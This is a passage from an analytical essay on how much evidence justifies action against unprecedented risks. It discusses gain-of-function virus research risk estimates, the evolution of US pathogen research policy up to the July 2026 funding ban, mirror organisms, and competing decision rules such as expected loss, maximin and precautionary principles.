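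Gryphon's main decision was to compare risks instead of estimating their absolute size. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, explained that the aim was to find how much the risk changes when scientists work with an enhanced virus instead of a natural one. Some of the unknowns then cancel out. For example, if workers tear gloves equally often with both viruses, the ratio of the two risks doesn't depend on how often that is, so nobody needs to know the rate. Much of the dispute between Fouchier and his critics was about such unknowns.

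Knowing that an enhanced virus is ten times as risky as a natural one isn't enough to judge whether the research is acceptable, because that also depends on how risky the natural virus is. The ratio also depends on which natural virus the analysts choose. An enhanced virus looks much less dangerous when compared with the 1918 pandemic virus than with seasonal influenza. At a National Academy of Sciences meeting in February 2016, Casagrande discussed using the 1918 virus for the comparison.

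Casagrande also told the meeting that few laboratory accidents would lead to even a local outbreak, and that only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. This result supports Fouchier's view that most accidents do no wider harm, but the risk could still be unacceptable if accidents are common enough or a pandemic is deadly enough.

The infection rate remained a weak point. Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* that the study "basically guesses" how often workers become infected. He examined only the chapter on accidents because he had less than a month to comment on a report of about a thousand pages.

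Gryphon fully quantified only the accident risks and partly quantified the security risks. It assessed the benefits in words, probably because no comparable chain of steps leads from an experiment to the lives it saves. An analyst can count infections among laboratory workers, but there is no record of pandemics that a ferret experiment prevented.

Lipsitch and Inglesby had suggested a partial solution in 2014. Funding agencies already judge which projects look most promising, so they could also ask what the same money would achieve in other influenza research or in developing better vaccines. Some benefits of the ferret experiments might be impossible to foresee, but the same is true of the alternatives, so unforeseen benefits are no reason to prefer the riskier work. This argument is persuasive, but someone must still judge the foreseeable benefits. A study that quantifies only the risks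 or only the benefits cannot show whether the benefits outweigh the risks, the question that had divided scientists in 2014.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Lipsitch and Inglesby ended their reply to Fouchier by citing Ord and colleagues' argument that a calculated risk is reliable only if the calculation is sound. They thought Fouchier's estimate was a prime candidate for upward correction.

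Ord and colleagues divide the ways in which an argument can fail into three parts:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

P(A) is the probability that the whole argument is sound. T means that the background theory is good enough for the purpose, M that the model built on it is good enough, and C that the calculations are correct. The laboratory dispute includes a possible example of each kind of failure. Scientists may be wrong about how well ferrets stand in for people, which would be a failure of theory. Treating safeguards as independent when they are not is a failure of the model. Calculating a toll of 2 million when it should have been nearer 20 million is a failure of calculation.

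Such failures are common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. Fouchier's result amounts to a chance of about 3 in 100 billion per year. Any argument of this length is far more likely than that to contain a serious flaw, so the chance of a flaw matters much more than the calculated figure.

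The correction makes little difference to a large probability. Ord and colleagues note that it might turn 10% into 10.001%. It therefore gives no reason to raise the 18% estimate, and it doesn't show that the 27% estimate is right. Doubts about a high estimate can just as easily lower it as raise it.

They also considered that their own argument might be wrong. In their example, the correction raised a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in a million. Even if there were a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance that the correction was needed would still raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

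The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva included a second, independent argument of the kind that Ord and colleagues recommend. Before the machine started up, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that any such black hole would vanish almost at once. In case that theory was wrong, they added that high-energy particles from space strike dense stars, which would not have survived if such black holes were dangerous. Several of Fouchier's safeguards, by contrast, are not independent, because they all fail if nobody notices the infection.

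Ord and colleagues also recommend testing a risk model against smaller and more frequent accidents. Laboratory infections could provide this test, but only if people record them properly. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish its incidents by safety level, so that analysts could at least calculate incident rates using the right number of laboratories.

### Screening laboratory workers

More recently, researchers have looked for ways to reduce the risk without first agreeing on its size. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked how much it would help to test laboratory workers regularly, even when they feel well. High-containment laboratories do not normally do this.

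In a simulated community of 1,000 people, one of the 20 laboratory workers had caught a virus similar to the original strain of COVID-19. Without routine testing, there was a 42% chance that at least 50 people would be infected within 100 days. Testing the workers once a week lowered this chance to 30% if the tests missed many infections and isolation was slow, and to 20% under more favourable assumptions. Testing five times a week lowered it to between 12% and 19%.

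The model starts with a worker who is already infected, so it cannot show how often workers become infected. An outbreak of 50 people is also far smaller than a pandemic, and a virus that behaved differently from COVID-19 would give different results. For the overall risk, Cohen and colleagues cite a later estimate by Klotz for 14 laboratories working with enhanced bird flu, which gives a 15.8% chance of a release over five years and about a 2.5% chance of a pandemic. They think the true risk is probably higher, because Klotz covered only one class of pathogen and the number of high-containment laboratories has grown since 2017.

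Screening is useful whichever estimate is right. Weekly tests that halved the chance of an infection becoming an outbreak would do so whether workers become infected once in 500 laboratory-years or once in a million. Routine tests also address the weakness that Fouchier's safeguards shared, because they can find an infection when nobody noticed the exposure. The size of the risk still affects whether screening is worth the trouble, though less than it affects the case for banning experiments.

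Some laboratory managers hesitate to screen workers because they consider their existing precautions sufficient, while others worry about the cost and about healthy workers who test positive. Cohen and colleagues assumed that their tests never gave false positives, so they may have made screening look easier than it would be. Screening is clearly possible, though, since a high-containment laboratory at Boston University routinely screened during the COVID-19 pandemic for infections that people might have caught in the community.

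## What evidence does US policy on dangerous pathogen research require now?

Since July 2026 the US government has refused to fund any experiment with a "substantial risk" of making a pathogen more dangerous in one of seven ways. The policy gives no estimate of how likely a laboratory pandemic is, the question on which Fouchier and his critics disagreed widely. Officials have instead changed what scientists must show to get funding, as they had several times in the previous decade.

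### Reviewing one experiment at a time

During the funding pause that began in 2014, the government asked its biosecurity advisory board (NSABB) what should come next. In a May 2016 draft, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research*, an NSABB working group concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. These were experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly virulent and likely to spread uncontrollably among people. This category was much narrower than the one covered by the pause, which included any increase in harmfulness or transmissibility in any mammal. Under the group's proposal, scientists could make a mild seasonal influenza virus slightly more transmissible without extra review, as long as it stayed mild.

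The group thought some studies should not go ahead, because their benefits did not justify their risks, but it wanted reviewers to decide this for each experiment. It also suggested collecting data on laboratory accidents so that policy could improve with the evidence.

The White House adopted this approach in January 2017 in its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms*. The guidance was not binding, but an agency could lift its pause if it set up a suitable review. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, did so that December.

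HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) kept the pause's phrase "reasonably anticipated". A funding agency had to send a project to a department-level review if it reasonably anticipated that the project would create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The project then had to meet all eight criteria, including that its benefits justified its risks, that no safer method could answer the question equally well, and that the laboratory had shown it could do the work safely.

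Another criterion required the pathogen to be a credible source of a future human pandemic. This addressed the objection of the board's dissenters in 2012 that a laboratory virus might never evolve in nature.

Scientists therefore had the burden of proof once their project reached the review. Before that, the burden was on anyone who wanted to stop them, because a project was reviewed only if the agency considering funding it decided that it qualified.

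### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

In May 2024 the White House combined these rules with older ones on "dual use" research, whose results could also help someone do harm. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) still relied on what people could reasonably anticipate and called for oversight in proportion to the risk. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* reported that more experiments would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists.

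Marc Lipsitch, who had helped lead the criticism of the ferret experiments, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but that he was disappointed the public would learn so little about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

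They had little chance to interpret it. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and on 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days. White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) also told officials to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defined this as research that could have significant societal consequences and that would "seek or achieve" at least one of seven outcomes:

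- making a pathogen or toxin more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct pathogen

Almost the same list appears in the 2017 framework, but there it was a guide to which projects deserved "extra care" from reviewers. Being on the list was now a reason to stop an experiment.

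The words "seek or achieve" also left a gap, because they cover results that a scientist intends or has already produced, but not results that are merely likely. Read literally, the order did not apply to a scientist who should have foreseen a more transmissible virus but wasn't trying to make one, at least until the virus existed.

NIH ended its support for dangerous pathogen research in countries of concern and in other countries without adequate oversight. It suspended its support for the rest. The replacement policy was more than ten months late. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the policy, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing". The magazine also reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

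### COVID-19 as evidence

The order stated that COVID-19 had "revealed the risk" of research on pathogens without adequate safeguards. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), went further and said that laboratory accidents or other biosecurity incidents had "likely caused" both COVID-19 and the 1977 influenza. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* rejected this reasoning. Many scientists think the evidence suggests that people caught the COVID-19 virus from wild or farmed animals.

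The dispute matters here because a laboratory origin could mean that the hazard is no longer unprecedented. It involves two separate claims, that the virus came from a laboratory and that scientists had enhanced it. If a natural virus escaped from a collection, COVID-19 would show how badly containment can fail, as the SARS infections in Beijing did on a far smaller scale, but it would not show that enhancement had made anything worse.

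A natural origin would support the argument that the world needs research on dangerous viruses to prepare for the next one, but it would not show how often laboratories leak.

In 2024, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, argued that "regardless of the origins" of the pandemic, the committee's investigations had revealed deeply inadequate oversight of risky experiments (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2024). Her argument is sounder than the fact sheet's because it doesn't depend on a fact that nobody has established. It is also more modest, because weak oversight doesn't show how likely a disaster is.

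Both sides can accept COVID-19, whatever its origin, as evidence of how much harm a new respiratory virus can do. Before 2020, Lipsitch and Inglesby had to estimate the toll of a laboratory pandemic from past influenza.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. It closes the gap in the order by adding a forecast to the ban, which now covers research that seeks a listed outcome, achieves it, or "has a substantial risk of achieving" it. A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes. The government may fund this work, but only after an independent review.

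| Policy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 framework | The agency reasonably anticipates an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Review against eight criteria |
| 2025 order | The work seeks or achieves a listed outcome | Suspension |
| 2026 policy, banned research | The work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome | No federal funding |
| 2026 policy, "potential" research | The work could potentially lead to a listed outcome | Independent review before funding |

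As a further condition, the 2025 and 2026 rules cover research only if it could have significant consequences for society. This is much easier to meet than the 2017 test, because officials need weaker evidence, and of a smaller harm. The 2017 framework required that the pathogen be *likely* to spread uncontrollably and *likely* to cause serious illness or death. The 2026 policy requires only that the research *could* cause substantial harm, such as a surge in hospital admissions that disrupts the health system or trade losses in an important farm commodity.

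The policy also applies to far more organisms. Parts of the earlier rules used a list of pathogens, whereas the new rules depend on the possible consequences of the research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this change as a move to a "risk-based approach". A list is easy to follow but omits dangers that nobody thought to include. The new definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, so the policy's scope is limited mainly by the words "substantial" and "significant".

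The policy doesn't define "substantial risk". It does define "potential": experts in the field would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", not merely consider it technically possible but highly unlikely. If experts agree that an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible, that is surely non-trivial, so the project needs at least a review. It is unclear whether 5% is also substantial, in which case the government can't fund the project at all, and experts often won't agree on the probability.

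### Who has to prove what

Under the new procedure, the lead scientist must decide before applying for funding whether the project falls into either category, and must attest to the answer in writing. An official at the university or institute certifies the application. If the project may be dangerous, the scientist and an internal committee analyze its risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund it, they then prepare a full assessment and a safety plan. A single government-wide review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides.

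In 2017, scientists could admit that an experiment would create a dangerous virus and still win approval by showing that the benefits justified it. They can now largely no longer do this. The review body must make sure that the research does not meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, and the safety plan must include any changes to the experiment needed to ensure this. Scientists must therefore supply evidence that a dangerous outcome won't happen, and no safeguard is enough to permit research in the banned category.

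Gronvall repeats an old objection to the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which is that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will do. The penalties now give this objection more force. A scientist who fails to recognise and report that a project has unexpectedly become dangerous can lose federal funding for up to five years, while one who wrongly reports a harmless project loses a few months to a review. Each year, the review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is safe. A sensible scientist will therefore report too much or choose another subject.

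The policy is unclear about how the benefits of research should count. Its opening paragraph says that in some clear cases the benefits do not outweigh the risks and the research should not happen "in any circumstance". But according to a footnote to the definition of the banned category, people should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against its possible harm. A generous reviewer could use that footnote to conclude that a vaccine study is not dangerous gain-of-function research, while a strict one could ignore it. Agencies can ask for a faster review in an emergency, but the policy does not say that a faster review can override the ban.

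The 2025 fact sheet criticised the previous policy for relying on self-reporting. The new policy still starts with the scientist's own assessment, though it adds audits and penalties. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work. This is partly true, because an outside recommendation makes it harder for an agency to approve a project it likes without proper scrutiny. But the agencies set up the review body, its members include government officials, and the funding agency still makes the final decision.

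### Mirror organisms

The most speculative hazard in the policy appears only in a footnote, which adds the "creation of mirror organisms" to the first of the seven outcomes. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life uses left-handed building blocks for its proteins and right-handed ones for its DNA. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one or found one in nature.

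In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror infection. The viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably not recognise mirror bacteria either, so they might spread unchecked through the environment. The scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away, and they wanted nobody to try unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

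Action on mirror bacteria rests almost entirely on reasoning about how they could cause harm. Asteroids have left craters and laboratory workers have caught SARS, but mirror bacteria have no record of accidents or near-misses and no close precedent in the distant past. Some experimental evidence supports individual steps in the reasoning, since mirror-image proteins resist digestion and often provoke only a weak immune response, but nobody has tested how the steps would combine in a living cell.

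One objection is that a mirror bacterium might starve, because most of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness. The scientists replied that some nutrients have no handedness. Other researchers think it is too early for a ban, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Biologists may understand the danger much better in ten years and find that it is smaller than it now seems.

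The case for acting early is still good, mainly because a ban on creating mirror organisms stops no experiment that anyone can currently carry out. Scientists can go on studying mirror-image molecules, which may make useful drugs. Those studies could also supply better evidence about the danger without creating it, which the ferret experiments could never do. The ban would be harder to defend if it also covered the molecules. It is also limited to federal funding, so a privately funded laboratory could still try to create a mirror organism.

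### Research on computers

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies once scientists propose to make such an agent. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy also calls for monitoring the risks from AI, and the White House science office is to convene a group for this purpose.

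The exemption for computer work makes sense if the worry is an accident, because computer work can't infect anyone, but it makes less sense if the worry is misuse. In 2011 the advisory board feared that published details would help someone make a dangerous virus, and a design on a computer could raise the same fear. The policy itself counts dangerous information among the possible harms of research, so the exemption seems to be based on a judgement that banning computer work would be too burdensome or too early, rather than on a finding that it is safe.

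### The suspended projects

The policy is based on three principles, Bhattacharya explained: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and scientists, institutions and funders must answer for their assessments. His official statement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026), called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

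There is a reasonable case for banning a whole category of research. When experts' estimates of a risk differ as widely as they did over the ferret experiments, the outcome of each project's review may depend mostly on who sits on the panel. A ban avoids that problem, but it also stops research that was never in dispute.

The suspensions since 2025 suggest that this is already happening. NIH has kept 40 projects on hold, whereas the 2014 pause initially affected 18. About half of the 40 involve tuberculosis, a serious disease that spreads slowly and that doctors can treat with antibiotics. Few scientists expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects study the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses and do not use pathogens directly. These suspensions came under the order's broader wording, and some of the projects may well pass the new review.

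The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) supports oversight but thinks the definitions are too broad and the penalties too high. ASM (2026) called the line between banned and "potential" research "ambiguous as written" and warned that shutting down whole categories of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of "taking the risk of prohibiting research".

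Gronvall has become much more critical since 2024. She told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that she thought the policy was meant to discourage any work related to infectious diseases. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, still wants stricter controls, but he said the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. His complaint is more telling because he has asked the government to restrict this research for more than a decade and can't tell whether it has done so.

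The policy also does little to improve the evidence. Institutions must report their risky projects every year, including privately funded ones, but the policy creates no new system for recording laboratory accidents, although the advisory board's working group suggested one in 2016. If officials review the policy in four years as planned, they may know much more about which experiments scientists wanted to do, but hardly any more about how often such experiments go wrong.

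### Waiting for the rules

How strict the policy is will depend on guidance that each funding agency has to write. One part of the policy gives the agencies 180 days to write it and another gives them 120, which would have ended on 17 November 2026. NIH is working to the shorter deadline, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A week after that deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy as one to watch and included no NIH guidance on it, though it did include NIH's new rules of 13 November on buying synthetic DNA. No other agency is known to have published guidance either.

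NIH will keep the projects on hold until its guidance and the review body are both in place. Until then, the scientists who run them have no way to show that their work is safe enough to resume.

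## How strong must the evidence be before acting is justified?

A rough estimate was enough to start the asteroid search, but SMPAG, the space agencies' planning group, set a numerical threshold for planning missions. The US rules on virus experiments use looser phrases such as "reasonably anticipated" and "substantial risk". Officials chose these standards case by case. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed general rules for such choices, but different rules often lead to different conclusions about the same measure.

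### Comparing expected losses

One rule is to act when a measure would prevent an expected loss greater than its cost. The rule clearly supports the asteroid search, because telescopes cost so little compared with the toll scientists had estimated.

The rule requires probabilities only precise enough to show whether the expected loss is above or below the cost. The estimates for the ferret experiments could not show this, because the risk was negligible by Fouchier's figure and intolerable by his critics' figures.

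Selgelid, the bioethicist whose analysis NIH commissioned during the funding pause, uses invented numbers to illustrate the calculation. In his example, without some proposed bird flu experiments, there is a 10% chance that the virus evolves naturally and kills 100 million people, so the expected toll is 10 million. With the experiments, a natural pandemic is just as likely, but there is a 50% chance of new control measures that would cut its toll to 40 million. The experiments also add a 1% chance that an accident or attack releases a virus like the natural one, and a 0.1% chance that an accident or attack releases a worse one. The worse virus would kill 1 billion people with the new control measures and 2.5 billion without them.

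The expected toll with the experiments is 9.66 million, so by this rule they should go ahead. The two totals are so close that a small change in the guesses would reverse the answer.

Selgelid doubts that anyone could do this calculation with real figures. Analysts would have to list every possible outcome and estimate its probability and value, and nobody can predict what malicious people will do with published results. He also questions whether people should always follow the calculation. A player might be offered a single roll of a die, losing $100,000 on a six and winning $20,001 on any other number. The average gain is 83 cents, yet almost anyone without millions to spare would refuse to play. A government might likewise reject the bird flu experiments to avoid a small chance of 2.5 billion deaths. But unlike the player, who loses nothing by refusing, a government that rejected the experiments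 would leave people less protected against a natural pandemic.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

A more cautious rule, called maximin, ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In Selgelid's example, it rejects the experiments because 2.5 billion deaths are worse than 100 million. It would reject them even if they were almost certain to save millions of lives, which makes it a poor general rule.

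According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only when four conditions hold: nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes, and the feared outcomes are realistic.

A ban on creating mirror organisms fits these conditions fairly well. Nobody can put a probability on the disaster, and scientists give up little because they can still study mirror-image molecules. The ferret experiments fit badly, since their supporters care a great deal about the possible gains, and a natural pandemic would be unacceptable too. Maximin does not help decide whether to build an asteroid deflection system in advance, because the worst outcome could end civilisation either way. Somebody could use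 the system to steer an asteroid into the Earth, or a large comet could arrive when there is no system to stop it.

### Weak and strong precaution

Treaties and laws more often rely on the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting before anyone has proved a danger. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under this version, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible harm may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

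A precautionary principle that only bars scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction doesn't require anyone to act. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that people who take no precautions still comply with it if they give another reason. Under such a rule, a NASA official could reject an asteroid search because it competed with basic research, as one did in the 1990s.

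About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. This version calls for precautions against any threat to human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version has the same three parts: a harm, a level of knowledge about what causes it, and a remedy. Changing any part produces a different rule. His analysis also works for rules that don't mention precaution:

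| Rule | Harm | Level of knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, without delay on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Causes and effects not fully established | "Precautionary measures" |
| SMPAG threshold, 2017 | Impact within 50 years by an asteroid over 50 metres wide | Probability over 1% | Plan possible missions |
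| US funding pause, 2014 | A more harmful or transmissible influenza, SARS or MERS virus | "Reasonably anticipated" | No new funding |
| US funding ban, 2026 | Any of seven outcomes, with significant consequences for society | "Substantial risk" | No federal funding |

The Wingspread remedy is the vaguest in the table. Turner and Hartzell explain that a precaution could mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, or arranging in advance to repair it. For a virus laboratory, these might be a ban, better equipment, a quarantine plan and a compensation fund. Their costs differ greatly, and the wording does not specify who should pay.

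Turner and Hartzell doubt that better drafting can solve the problem, because a more precise rule is easier to refute with a case where it gives a bad answer. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) had this difficulty in 2025, when asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the group's precise threshold for planning missions but members decided it was too early to recommend one.

### Precautions that carry risks

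In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more basic objection to the strong version. Precautions can be dangerous too, so a rule against creating any risk forbids every option, including doing nothing. Selgelid applies this objection to pathogen research. The strong version forbids the experiments because a virus might escape, and it also forbids abandoning them because they might help control a pandemic.

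Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems usable only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they tend to believe that nature is benign. Both habits could distort the argument over laboratory viruses, since nobody can identify the people who would have been saved if an abandoned experiment had led to a vaccine. But these habits don't show that critics of the experiments have overestimated the danger.

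The objection succeeds against a rule that treats all risks alike, but it doesn't show that the risks on each side are equally large. For an asteroid search, they clearly aren't. Sunstein himself thinks it makes sense to spend money on preventing unlikely disasters, as governments do against terrorism.

Sunstein also proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes. As Selgelid describes it, governments should avoid actions that could cause a catastrophe, but only if the catastrophe is more than a remote theoretical possibility. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) defends special precautions against worst-case scenarios.

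This rule easily permits the asteroid search. It would support the funding pause if a laboratory pandemic were likely enough, but the scientists disagreed about how likely one was. Selgelid notes that people with different attitudes to risk will set different thresholds. The rule can also contradict itself when both doing the research and refusing to do it carry a catastrophic risk above the threshold.

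Such a rule needs some exception for small risks, because otherwise the slightest increase in catastrophic risk could outweigh any benefit. But if reviewers ignore small increases in risk, they could approve, one at a time, a thousand experiments that are dangerous when taken together. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that two ways of writing the exception each break a condition that any good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet.

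The philosopher Steve Clarke asks why this kind of research needs a precautionary principle, since a cost-benefit analysis should already include any plausible and serious risk. One answer, which Turner and Hartzell quote from the journalist Michael Pollan, is that analysts leave out whatever they can't quantify. This is a fair criticism of many studies, but it doesn't always favour precaution. In the assessment that the US government commissioned, the benefits were harder to quantify than the accidents.

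### Disasters that anyone can imagine

Manson calls one extreme version the catastrophe principle. It requires precautions against any catastrophe that is possible for all anyone knows, however weak the evidence. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics reply that God might instead punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, any precaution might lead to a catastrophe of its own, so the principle requires people both to take the precaution and to avoid it.

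The usual reply is to count only threats with a minimally plausible mechanism. Gardiner does this by requiring that outcomes be realistic, and the philosopher David Resnik does it by calling for reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plausible threat in Resnik's sense can be extremely improbable, but scientific arguments must support it, such as an analogy with something that has already happened.

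The dangers of a precaution should have to meet the same test. Nobody has described a plausible way for an asteroid search to cause a catastrophe, so an imaginary one is no reason to stop the search. But nuclear explosives kept on standby against comets could plausibly cause one, because somebody could misuse them. The test therefore answers Manson's objection when either the threat or the precaution, but not both, is plausibly catastrophic. When both are, people still have to judge which danger is greater.

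Regulators have to decide how much evidence makes a threat plausible. Turner and Hartzell call this the threshold problem. A rule that requires too little evidence would apply to almost every activity, while one that requires too much would exclude the uncertain cases it was meant for. Mirror bacteria are a borderline case, because scientists have evidence for only some of the steps that would lead to disaster.

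### Acting early or waiting to learn

When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, Sunstein recommends that they buy an "option" to prevent it later. The idea comes from finance, where an investor can pay now for the right to make a purchase later.

Suppose a council wants to flood a valley for a reservoir worth £10 million. There is a 20% chance that a plant in the valley grows nowhere else, in which case flooding would cause a loss of £40 million. Flooding now is worth £2 million on average (10 − 0.2 × 40). A one-year survey could establish whether the plant grows elsewhere, but the delay would cost £1 million. If the council waits, there is an 80% chance that it can safely build the reservoir and a 20% chance that it will leave the valley alone, so waiting is worth £7 million on average (0.8 × 10 − 1). Waiting is therefore the better choice, even though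 flooding now would be better than never flooding.

Waiting would be the wrong choice if the delay cost more than £6 million, or if the survey couldn't identify the plant.

Regulators may have reason to act early or to hold back, depending on which step is harder to undo. An early funding pause keeps more options open because a government can lift it, whereas nobody can recall a virus once it has spread around the world. The same reasoning supports Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait before building an asteroid deflection system, which would be hard to get rid of once it was in the wrong hands.

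A pause can also do damage that is hard to undo. Selgelid notes that stricter rules may discourage scientists from entering a field, and those who leave may not return when funding resumes.

Waiting is useful only if someone uses the time to learn more about the risk. The US government commissioned a risk assessment during the 2014 pause, but the researchers' 2012 moratorium ended without one.

The evidence also has to come before the harm. SMPAG could wait in 2025 because telescopes could still track the asteroid 2024 YR4. But if only a pandemic could convince people that an experiment was dangerous, waiting for the evidence would mean accepting the risk. The same problem arises in the argument over AI law.

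### Eight dimensions and no pass mark

Selgelid doubts that any formula can settle these questions. The framework he wrote for the US review of pathogen research grades each study on eight dimensions:

- the importance of the research question
- the prospect of answering it, with benefits that outweigh the risks
- the effort to reduce risk, including the use of safer research that would work equally well
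- the ability to manage the risks that remain
- the fairness with which benefits and risks fall on different people
- the extent to which decisions reflect the public's values and attitude to risk
- the quality of the evidence on all these points
- the extent to which other countries accept the research

None of the dimensions has a required minimum, and a strength on one can make up for a weakness on another. For example, a study whose risks would be hard to manage might still be acceptable if it could help control an even greater danger. In 2017, the US government instead required projects to meet all eight of its criteria.

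Selgelid's reason is that importance, fairness and confidence are matters of degree, and he finds it hard to believe that evidence becomes adequate at a precise point. That is a good argument about ethics, but a funding agency still has to either fund a study or reject it. Selgelid accepts that the framework gives clear guidance only for the best and worst studies, and he wants the public's values to guide decisions about the rest. The framework might also be easier to manipulate than a list of requirements, because a panel that likes a project can find a strength to offset its weaknesses.

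The framework does include questions that a calculation of expected deaths leaves out. Two of its dimensions, fairness and acceptance abroad, apply equally well to asteroid deflection, which could shift the danger from one country to another.

### Raising the standard with the cost

There is a good case for requiring stronger evidence for costlier measures. If two measures would prevent the same harm and one costs ten times as much, the expected-loss rule requires the harm to be ten times as probable to justify the costlier one. People can often agree on which measure is cheaper even if nobody can give a precise probability. In the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, the European Environment Agency discusses using different strengths of evidence for different purposes and warns against demanding very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

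Selgelid similarly distinguishes refusing to fund a study from censoring it. Censorship needs stronger grounds because it interferes directly with free speech and academic freedom, whereas an agency that refuses funding may only have found a better use for taxpayers' money.

Requiring stronger evidence for more expensive measures also helps governments decide what to do first. They can begin with cheap measures that improve the evidence, such as searching for asteroids or recording laboratory accidents, and use the results to decide whether more expensive ones are worthwhile.

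The weakness of this approach is that people also disagree about the downsides of acting. NASA can publish the price of a telescope, but banning an experiment means losing discoveries that scientists would have made, and estimates of those can be as speculative as estimates of a laboratory pandemic. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether scientific knowledge is valuable for its own sake, or how much benefits in the distant future should count. Selgelid thinks no risk assessment can settle such questions.

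People in poor countries also have less to lose from a ban on the research than people in rich countries. They may be exposed to an escaped virus but unable to get the vaccines that the research makes possible. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing people to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system that benefits them.

If more costly measures require stronger evidence, opponents of a measure have a reason to exaggerate its cost, and supporters have a reason to understate it. Claims about cost therefore need evidence too, and someone must be responsible for supplying it.

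## What evidence is there about AI hazards that have not occurred?

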